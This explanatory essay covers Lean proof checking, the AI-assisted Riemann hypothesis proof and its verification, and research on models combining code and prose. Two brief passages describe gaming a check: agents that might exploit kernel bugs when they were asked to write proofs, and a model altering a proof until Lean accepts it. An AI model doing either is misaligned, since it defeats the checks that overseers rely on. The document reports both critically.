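
Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which the kernel wrongly accepted because of a missing check. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a proof of a plain contradiction. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of that report.

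Users can export a proof and check it with a second, independently written kernel. The false Collatz proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. Paulson took this as a sign that independent checkers add little, and wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura drew a different conclusion, because the false proof needed two separate bugs and the current version of nanoda had already fixed one of them. Shortly afterwards, a search with an AI specialized in cybersecurity found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This is some evidence that an up-to-date second checker helps.

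Lean's developers have since added four more kernels in version 4.35 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that anything it accepts is consistent, assuming that a form of set theory is. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked it, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

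In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI agent look for kernel bugs unless someone had told it to. The worry was that agents might do this instead of writing the proofs that users asked for.

### The Riemann hypothesis

These precautions mattered on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. The proof consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean, and it also covered the generalized hypothesis for the related Dirichlet L-functions.

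The statement was much easier to inspect than the proof. Alpöge and Claude didn't have to write their own definition of the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained one, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The definition takes two lines of Lean and matches the description above, except that it also excludes the number 1. The zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean assigns every function a value everywhere. A reader still has to trust or inspect the definition of the zeta function, but that is also in Mathlib, where specialists have reviewed it.

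The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Several people had run the checks, including the mathematicians Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo. Each check addressed a different way in which the proof could have failed:

| Check | Problem it would reveal |
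|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken parts |
| List the axioms behind the theorems | Unproved assumptions and unfinished steps |
| Compare the Mathlib files with official copies | A library altered to make the theorem easier |
| Compare the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | A statement that differs from the Riemann hypothesis |
| Recheck the proof with several kernels | An invalid step that one kernel had missed |

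All of them passed, and the theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. One of the tools used for the fourth check was Comparator. As its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, explains, the user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem without proving it, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then tests whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. Con-leche made the same comparison independently.

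The kernels checked an exported copy of the proof that can't run any code, so malicious instructions in the 17 million lines could not have affected them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda took about 28 minutes with 80 processor threads and con-leche just over three minutes with 64. Older versions of con-leche and its Rust translation neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one construction in it. The current version of con-leche accepted it.

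Anyone with about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space can repeat the main check from Sutherland's files. Rubinstein also published his checking scripts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both men used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help run their checks, but the results came from Lean and the independent kernels.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

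Alpöge's proof was far longer than necessary, but outsiders found it hard to shorten. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest built up the mathematics it needed. Volunteers tried to remove code that the final theorems never used, but this cut at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines. A second edition, with explanations for readers, has about 300,000. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine if Mathlib is already compiled.

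A rewritten proof needs to go through every check again, because an earlier certificate applies only to the earlier files. By November 26, Rubinstein had compiled all 794 modules of the compact edition, confirmed that it used only the three standard axioms, and run Comparator with six kernels, all of which accepted it. Comparator couldn't run in its usual isolated environment on his computers, but Sutherland ran it with isolation and got the same result.

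### A valid proof that few people understand

Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in prose. His announcement said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length at 60,000 pages. Jay had scaled down the 250,000 figure to estimate that a prose version of the compact proof would take fewer than 1,300 pages. Starting from 60,000 instead gives about 310 pages, so the estimate is rough.

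*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's reaction that "we don't even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians have something like the check of six remainders in the earlier example, but not yet anything like the argument from three consecutive numbers. They know that the Riemann hypothesis has no exceptions, and results that depended on it no longer have to assume it. But they don't have an idea they could explain to a colleague or try on another problem.

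Whether 17 million lines of Lean deserve to be called a proof depends partly on what proofs are for, since an argument can be valid whether or not anyone understands it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people understanding, which rules out the Lean text. Hales cares most about the consistency and reliability of mathematics, and by that standard a formal proof does better than an ordinary one. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

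Before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that his field should put less emphasis on proving results first and more on what he calls digestion, which includes explaining and refereeing results. In the lecture McBurnett quotes, he says the most valuable work comes when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof."

With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann hypothesis in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and some further estimates, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered assumptions. The guide doesn't yet prove any of the thirteen outright, although Lean has confirmed the theorem itself.

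A written proof can contain errors even when the theorem is true. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, point out that a model translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, doesn't correspond to the prose proof that OpenAI announced. The Lean proof can establish the theorem without showing that the written argument works.

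They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. Their argument concerns the worst cases and doesn't show how often translation fails in practice. Rubinstein's guide is a translation in the other direction, from Lean into prose. Readers will have to check its explanations themselves, or have someone formalize the guide and compare the two step by step.

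## Tasks that only partly fit into code

Suppose someone wants to count the sarcastic remarks in a conversation. A few lines of Python can go through the remarks and keep the count, but nobody knows how to write a function that reliably recognizes sarcasm. "Great, another meeting" may be sincere or sarcastic, depending on who writes it and why. A language model can often tell the difference, though it may lose count in a long conversation.

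### A program with lines that only a model can run

*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024; first released in December 2023) divides such a task between Python and the model, line by line. The model writes a program that may call undefined functions, such as `is_sarcastic`. Python tries each line in turn and, if the line runs, updates the program state (the current values of all variables). If a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the history of the state, and predicts the state after the failed line. Python then continues with the next line.

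For a conversation of three remarks, the program might be:

```python
remarks = ["Great, another meeting.",
           "It starts at ten.",
           "I can hardly wait."]
count = 0
for remark in remarks:
    sarcastic = is_sarcastic(remark)
    if sarcastic:
        count += 1
answer = count
```

The state then changes as follows:

| Line | Run by | Change in the state |
|---|---|---|
| `remarks = [...]` | Python | `remarks` holds the three remarks |
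| `count = 0` | Python | `count = 0` |
| `for`, first time | Python | `remark = "Great, another meeting."` |
| `sarcastic = is_sarcastic(remark)` | Model | `sarcastic = True` |
| `if sarcastic: count += 1` | Python | `count = 1` |
| `for`, second time | Python | `remark = "It starts at ten."` |
| `sarcastic = is_sarcastic(remark)` | Model | `sarcastic = False` |
| `if sarcastic: count += 1` | Python | None |
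| `for`, third time | Python | `remark = "I can hardly wait."` |
| `sarcastic = is_sarcastic(remark)` | Model | `sarcastic = True` |
| `if sarcastic: count += 1` | Python | `count = 2` |
| `answer = count` | Python | `answer = 2` |

Putting the judgment on its own line helps. In Li and colleagues' example, `answer += is_sarcastic(...)`, the judgment shares a line with an addition. Python can't run any of that line, so the model has to predict the new total, doing the addition as well as the judgment.

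Anyone can rerun the Python lines, and the saved state shows each judgment separately. A reader who thinks the third remark was sincere can change its `True` to `False` and get 1. But running the code can't settle whether the remark was sincere, and a second run of the model may give a different judgment.

Exact addition doesn't make the total accurate. Suppose a language model labels 100 remarks as sarcastic or not, and Python counts the ones labeled sarcastic. If 10 are sarcastic and the model labels 90% of each kind correctly, it finds 9 of the 10 on average and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. Python's count then averages 18, although only 10 remarks are sarcastic.

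Chain of Code also weakens the simplest check, whether the program runs. In an ordinary program, a misspelled variable name produces an error message. Chain of Code passes any line that fails to the language model, which may guess a value and hide the mistake.

### Large gains on algorithms, few on language

Li and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that earlier language models found difficult. These are the averages for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was already dated at the time:

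| Method | Algorithmic tasks (%) | Language tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 41 | 67 |
| Chain of thought | 71 | 74 |
| Program run by Python alone | 80 | 18 |
| Program simulated by the model alone | 58 | 68 |
| Chain of Code | 95 | 74 |

In Snarks, one of the language tasks, the model must pick which of two statements is sarcastic. Python alone scored 0%, chain of thought 71% and Chain of Code 76%. The model also scored 76% when it simulated the whole program, so using Python did not improve the score. That makes sense, because the task requires judgment but no counting.

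Chain of Code and chain of thought have equal averages on language tasks largely because of one task, ordering adjectives. English speakers say "small square grey Japanese cloth shoe," with size before shape and shape before color. The program lists the usual order, the model only has to classify each adjective, and Python compares the positions. Chain of Code scored 98% on this task, compared with 64% for chain of thought and 62% when the model simulated every line. On the other 11 language tasks, Chain of Code averaged about three points less than chain of thought. It did especially badly at judging whether a change to a name was funny (55% against 70%).

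The advantage shrank with a stronger model. With GPT-4 and three solved examples per task, Chain of Code scored 91% overall and chain of thought scored 88%.

In the original version, the model could change simple values such as numbers and lists, but not custom Python objects. Nightjar, the system described in *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025), removed this limit. It lets a programmer put an English instruction inside a Python program, and the model that carries it out can read and change the program's variables and objects, or end a loop. These programs were on average 39.6% shorter than versions with hand-written connecting code, and 4% to 19% more accurate, but some took over four times as long to run. They may also be harder to check, since one instruction can change several parts of the program's state.

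### When models choose wrongly between code and prose

Many systems let the model decide whether to write a program. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) tests this decision with six models on 14 tasks, including multiplication, counting letters, working out dates, logic puzzles and planning for robots. One model, o1-preview, did only five of the tasks. Code can solve all 14, so the study shows when models wrongly avoid code but not how well they recognize a task like detecting sarcasm, where code alone won't work.

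GPT-4o with OpenAI's Code Interpreter multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in Python, and got both right. For numbers in between, it often still used text and sometimes got the answer wrong. The weaker models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to Python at smaller numbers and got every product right. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's overconfidence in its own reasoning.

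Telling a model to use code doesn't always help. In the game of 24, the player combines given numbers to make 24, and a program can try every combination. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o never wrote such a program and solved 18% of the games. It solved 23% when told to answer in text and 5% when told to use code. The code it wrote on request often checked only a few expressions it had already thought of. With a longer prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, GPT-4o solved 88%.

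On questions about dates, GPT-4o scored 88% in text and 64% with code. In one question, Jane quit her job on March 20, 2020, 176 days have passed since then, and the task is to find the date one year before today. The answer is September 12, 2019, but GPT-4o's program left out the 176 days. Chen and colleagues suggest that having to write code restricts a model's reasoning. The error in this example could equally be an ordinary dropped condition, as with the broken bottles.

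Some evidence suggests that requiring a particular format can harm reasoning, though the formats tested did not include code. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six open models lost accuracy on average. Three of the four commercial models lost almost none or improved, provided that software didn't also force the output to be valid. Most of the loss disappeared when a model reasoned freely first and formatted the answer afterwards. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that the losses occur when a problem is already close to the limit of the model's ability.

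Chen and colleagues compared seven existing ways of steering models and three of their own. No method was best on every task. The scores below are relative to the best result that any method achieved on the same task, averaged over tasks and models:

| Method | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 72.8 | 575 |
| Text only | 73.9 | 1,016 |
| Code only | 77.2 | 683 |
| Model rates its confidence in text and code, then picks one | 69.4 | 1,408 |
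| Model answers both ways, then combines the answers | 79.5 | 3,680 |

Answering with both code and text scored highest but used more than five times as many tokens as code alone. Using the models' confidence ratings to choose between code and text worked poorly on average. It worked fairly well for GPT-4o but very badly for Mixtral, a weaker model.

Models in 2026 still misjudged when to call a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Qwen3-8B called a calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of arithmetic questions, while Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but didn't call it on 39.0%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's tool calls didn't fully match the cases where a tool helped. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts that reduced unnecessary calls also suppressed calls that hard questions needed.

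### Moving back and forth between prose and code

A model can also combine prose and code on the same problem. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) gave four ordinary models a Python environment and up to ten turns per problem. In each turn, the model could write prose, code or both, and it saw the code's output before continuing. One task was to write a paragraph whose sentences ended with particular words. The model drafted the paragraph in prose, used code to check the endings, and corrected a mistake it found.

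Their method, CodeAdapt, also puts two solved examples in the prompt. The model makes several attempts at each of five training problems. Software then tests which successful attempts, used as examples, most help the model solve the other training problems. The comparison was with four related models that companies had trained to reason at length:

| Task | Ordinary models, prose | CodeAdapt | Reasoning models |
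|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 35.2 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Writing under constraints (Collie) | 26.5 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MuSR) | 56.2 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Listing unrelated words (Creativity) | 76.1 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Reaching a target number (Countdown) | 39.7 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
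| Zebra puzzles | 51.2 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Average | 46.6 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

CodeAdapt did better on average than the reasoning models in three of the four pairs of models. It used 10% to 81% fewer tokens and took 16% to 47% less time. Preparing the examples cost less than $25 per model for all eight tasks. On AIME, however, the reasoning models were 23 points ahead.

The paper's title slightly overstates the contribution of code. Without examples, access to Python raised the average score only from 46.6 to 48.3, and scores on all three language tasks fell. The reasoning models apparently received no examples, so some of CodeAdapt's advantage may come from its examples. When Zhang and colleagues tested two models with examples but no code, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82.2% on typos, higher than its 72.4% with code. Averaged over all eight tasks, though, both models did much better with examples and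 code than with examples alone.

In a sample of Gemini's solutions, the amount of code suited the task. About 80% of the reasoning was in code for Zebra puzzles, 20% for AIME, 10% for listing unrelated words, and almost none for reading comprehension. It seems that a model given a few examples can choose reasonably between code and text without being told to prefer either.

### Reasoning that runs out of tokens

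Mixing formats may work less well when tokens are scarce. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) had four models solve AIME problems using only code, only plain-language comments, both, a standard chain of thought, or no written reasoning. They measured how many tokens each model normally used in each format, then limited the model to between 10% and 70% of that number.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 43% with code at the 30% limit and 47% at the 50% limit, but 0% with comments at both. Grok 4.1 scored 90% at the 30% limit with either code or comments, but 80% with both, and the combination was not the best format at any limit. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, in which case Grok's ten-point difference would be only three problems.

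Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished loop still conveys the plan, while an unfinished sentence may lose its meaning. They didn't test this. The answers in the code condition came from running the code, and Python can't run an unfinished loop, so a more likely explanation is the one Lin and Xu formalized, that a program can fit within a token limit that the written-out calculation exceeds. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The formats may also have been allowed different numbers of tokens, because each limit was a percentage of that format's usual length.

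Su and colleagues also found that cutting reasoning short can be worse than not reasoning at all. At the 50% limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with a chain of thought and 53% without written reasoning. They infer that unfinished reasoning misleads the model. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for similar results, which is that the model runs out of tokens before it writes its answer. With 512 tokens for each GSM8K problem, Qwen3-8B finished its reasoning on 37.4% of problems and got 99.0% of those right. It got only 31.8% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 93.1% when it answered without a long chain of thought.

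Unfinished reasoning can still be useful if something else produces the answer. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, passed unfinished reasoning to a separate model that only picks among multiple-choice options. On questions where a 1,500-token limit cut the reasoning off, this was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than forcing the original model to answer. Misleading fragments may explain some failures, but they can't explain all of them.

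Su and colleagues attribute the poor results of mixing code and comments to the effort of switching between formats. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such switching doesn't generally hurt performance. Comments made up 71.4% of one Gemini model's output on a programming benchmark and 0.1% of a Nemotron model's, yet the two solved almost the same share of problems. When weaker models continued from a stronger model's comments, correct comments raised their success rate by 17.2 points on average, while comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8. The content of the comments mattered far more than their presence. These tests didn't impose the tight token limits used in *Broken Chains*, where comments left fewer tokens for the program.

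### What returns when a program can call a model

When everything has to be code, judgment that follows no explicit rule is lost first. Python's score of 0% on Snarks is an extreme case. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, in puzzles about what distinguishes two groups of pictures, prose suited high-level concepts and programs suited exact calculation. Letting a program call a model restores this kind of judgment, along with background knowledge. For example, to find the holiday 314 days after Valentine's Day in 2024, the model can supply February 14, Python can add the days, and the model can recognize December 24 as Christmas Eve.

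The link between the rule and the result is weaker when a program leaves a step to the language model. If a program sorts shapes by their number of corners, a reader can see that corners decide the outcome. But if the model evaluates a function named `is_sarcastic`, it may be responding to exclamation marks, and a reader can't tell that from the code.

A model call doesn't restore the freedom to change the plan. In the sarcasm program, the loop stays the same even if the third remark shows that the speakers are quoting a film. The model could take this into account when judging that remark, but it has already judged the first two. CodeAdapt allows such a change because the model sees the results of one step before it writes the next, and its two test models gained 15% and 21% when they had ten turns instead of two. (A program that sends parts of a very long document to a model faces the same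 choice between a fixed plan and one that can change.)

The program also has to classify each remark as sarcastic or not, whereas a person could answer, "Two, or three if she was joking about the schedule." Adding a third value, `unclear`, would allow some of this flexibility, as leaving "reasonable notice" partly undefined does in a leave policy. Python could then report at least two and at most three sarcastic remarks, and a reader could check the uncertain one.

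## Several models working on one problem

Models that discuss a problem in prose can question each other's reading of it. A finished program passes on one method, usually without the doubts and alternatives that came up while the model was writing it. Take the problem about Allan, who has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis." If the question is how many items he ends up with, a model might write:

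```python
cannolis = 40
corns = 2 * cannolis
cannolis = cannolis + 60
corns = corns + (cannolis - 40)
print(cannolis + corns)
```

The program prints 240. In prose, the model might have added that "the number of cannolis" could also mean the 60 Allan has just bought, which would make the total 200. A second model could argue for that reading, but if it receives only the program, it has to notice the ambiguity itself. A comment in the code could record the doubt, but it wouldn't change the output.

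An advantage of passing programs between models is that the recipient can run them without understanding them. Python gives the same output for the same code, no matter which model wrote it or how weak the model running it is. A model that receives written reasoning has to follow it, and may miscopy a number or make a mistake in a later step.

### Reviewing prose and reviewing code

*Corex* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2023) had five copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo work on the same problem. In one arrangement, one copy wrote a solution and the others reviewed it in turn, each starting from the latest version. The solution was either a chain of thought or a program. If it was a program, Python ran the final version.

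| Problems | Prose, one model (%) | Prose, reviewed (%) | Program, one model (%) | Program, reviewed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.5 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| GSM-Hard | 39.0 | 50.8 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| FinQA | 46.1 | 52.5 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| ConvFinQA | 50.4 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 54.2 |

On GSM-Hard, which uses large numbers, reviewers of code did far better than reviewers of prose. But a single program writer already scored 62.1%, so review added only 1.5 points, compared with 11.8 for prose. Review also helped prose more than code on GSM8K and FinQA. The simpler explanation is that reviewers can find calculation errors in prose solutions that programs avoid. Programs may instead omit signs of uncertainty that a reviewer could act on, but reviewers of code could apparently also see the first model's chain of thought, so the results don't show what happens when reviewers see only the program.

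Commonsense and factual questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, had no useful program to review, so Sun and colleagues used only prose for them. Review raised average accuracy on these questions from 74.8% to 76.4%. In another arrangement, two teams discussed each problem separately, because models that share everything may settle on the same mistake. A judge chose between the teams' answers if they disagreed. Discussion did slightly better than review on the commonsense questions (76.8%) but reached only 45.9% on GSM-Hard.

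### What a message leaves out

Models working together can use formats other than ordinary prose or a runnable program. In *Beyond Natural Language* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), two models each received part of a text and took turns exchanging messages until they could answer a question about it. An added instruction encouraged them to choose a more compact format than ordinary prose. Across three datasets and two pairs of models, the instruction cut token use by 9% to 73%, and in all six comparisons the answers matched the reference answers at least as well as without it.

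No program executed the messages, so the savings came from the format alone. The models often chose a terse, structured style similar to KQML, a 1990s language for software agents. But the models mostly had to pass on facts from a text, so the result doesn't show whether a compact message can convey doubt about what a question means.

A message can be accurate and still omit what the recipient needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one model knows which of two equally common connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Whichever type each model has seen, it can truthfully report a 50% chance that the order is right, and combining the two reports leaves the chance at 50%. If the models exchange the connector types instead, they can tell whether the order is right.

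Chu and Shen measure the loss as the extra uncertainty that remains when a recipient sees only the reports:

```text
information lost = H(outcome | reports) − H(outcome | all the evidence)
```

H is the average uncertainty about the outcome, in bits. For the connectors, H is 1 bit given the reports, the same as for a coin toss, and 0 given the types, so the reports lose all the information the types carry about the outcome. In a test with 60 such orders, which also specified capacity and temperature, combining probability reports gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications to a model gave 60.

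Probabilities can sometimes be combined without the data behind them. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three sensors with independent errors are each right 70% of the time. If two report a fault and one doesn't, we can multiply their separate odds without seeing the original readings. This gives 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, a 70% chance of a fault.

A final answer can lose information in the same way. If one model reports 240 items for Allan and another reports 200, the answers show that the models disagree but not why. If the models exchange programs, the difference can be traced to one line, where one program subtracts 40 from 100 and the other subtracts 40 from 60. Comparing programs can therefore reveal that models interpreted the question differently, provided that they wrote the programs independently.

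Chu and Shen also tested whether it helps for one model to request the information it needs before another sends it. One model had a repair manual with 16 or 64 entries, and a second could identify the entry it needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second model requested its entry first, and 74 when the first model had to send as much of the manual as would fit. When a more compact code let the whole manual fit, requesting the entry first made no difference.

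With 1,024 entries, the complete manual still fit into 256 tokens, but the model reading it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly when limited to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. With a limit of 32,768, it answered all 25. A few lines of Python could have looked up each entry exactly, so in this case giving the model a program would have been better than raising the limit.

### Continuing another model's reasoning

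One model can pass a method to another in prose only if the second model can continue the first one's reasoning. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 5,000 problems from MATH by cutting off one model's chains of thought and having a weaker model finish them. The cuts were made where a chain reached a quarter, half and three quarters of its total log-probability, so their positions depended on the first model's uncertainty as well as on length.

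Gemma-3-4B solved 68.1% of the problems alone, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 60.8%.

| Started by | Finished by | Cut at 25% (%) | Cut at 50% (%) | Cut at 75% (%) | Second model alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 47.8 |

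Every combination did worse than the model that started the chain did alone. After an early handover, the second model could even do worse than it did alone. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 47.8% to 43.6% when it continued the first part of Gemma's reasoning.

Lu and colleagues' table doesn't clearly support their conclusion that reasoning transfers better within a model family than between families. Llama-3.1-8B finished reasoning chains more successfully than Gemma-3-1B did, whichever model had started them, probably because Llama is the stronger model. The early handover from one Llama model to another also lowered accuracy. The models were small or old, and the tests covered only mathematics.

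When a second model succeeds after a handover, it may have used the first model's reasoning or only copied its answer. To separate these possibilities, *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided chains of thought from three open models into ten parts and revealed them gradually to four weaker models. The weaker models had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning first in the other.

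With the complete chain, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones. On AIME problems, the average gap was 0.2 points, although the weaker models solved only 16% to 46% of the problems alone. When they had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the chain had stated the answer, so most of that success was copying. But when they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the chain stated it.

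The weaker model may have achieved some of those early successes on its own, so Cheng and colleagues looked at 494 cases in which it had failed without help and the answer hadn't yet appeared. In about half, the partial chain supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a division into cases, and in most of the others, intermediate results, so unfinished prose can evidently help another model solve a problem.

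Written plans and advice can also transfer between models. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), three models wrote programs from solution plans by stronger models, and in every combination they did at least as well as with their own plans. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) found that written procedures from a Qwen model raised a Gemma model's accuracy on image tasks from 27.7% to 45.0%, close to the 46.5% it reached with its own procedures. But the benefit may be smaller when the advice comes from another model. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), a model gained 3.5 points on average from advice based on its own reasoning and 1.3 points from advice based on another model's.

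### Handing over code

No published study seems to have repeated these handover tests with unfinished programs or formulas in place of prose. A finished program would make the test trivial, since a recipient that only runs it gets the writer's answer, right or wrong. A more informative test would present the same misreading in prose and in code, then count how often recipients correct it in each form.

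The closest available evidence concerns code that a recipient builds on. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on simple problems in deliberately awkward languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Claude Opus 4.6 usually wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. On one problem, the Brainfuck it wrote directly failed, but a Python program then generated a version 13 times as long that passed.

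Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents a written summary of this strategy, or the summary together with Python helper code taken mainly from Opus's work. The helper code contained no solutions to the test problems. The table shows how many of 80 problems each agent solved:

| Agent | Language | Alone | With written advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
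| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice alone did almost nothing, but the code let Sonnet match Opus's 64 on Brainfuck. Evidently, building a generator was much harder than knowing that one would help. Haiku hardly benefited from the same code, so code works equally well for any recipient only if the recipient just has to run it. The experiment shows that code can convey a method better than advice does. But the problems had clear instructions and automatic tests, so it doesn't test what happens when the first model has misunderstood the question.

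### Mixing text, code and search

Models can also solve a problem separately in different ways and then compare results. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 15 agents, all running the same Gemini model. Some reasoned only in text, while others could run code, search the web or do both. In each round, every agent received the question and all the reasoning and answers from the previous round, then wrote a new solution. After at least two rounds, a model decided when to stop, and a majority vote determined the final answer.

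| Model | Test | One attempt (%) | Majority vote (%) | TUMIX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 21.6 | 28.4 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPQA Diamond | 84.6 | 84.9 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 87.3 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Humanity's Last Exam | 9.7 | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPQA Diamond | 50.0 | 63.1 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 |

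The majority vote used repeated attempts by a single agent with code and search, at about the same cost as TUMIX. TUMIX did better in every row, although its lead on AIME with the Pro model was only one or two of 60 problems. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions.

Variety seems to explain part of the gain. Fifteen different agents did better than one strong agent sampled 15 times, and a group with both code and search did better than groups with only one. The agents read each other's reasoning as well as their answers, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from sharing prose.

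More discussion didn't always help. After the second round, the agents increasingly gave the same answer, whether right or wrong, and some correct answers disappeared. Discussion lets models question each other's reading of a problem, but it can evidently also lead them to abandon a correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one agent had the right answer to 65% or more of the questions, but accuracy never rose much above 34%. On GPQA, the agents' average score fell after the second round. Letting a model stop the discussion early kept nearly all the accuracy at 49% of the cost.

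### When prose and a program agree

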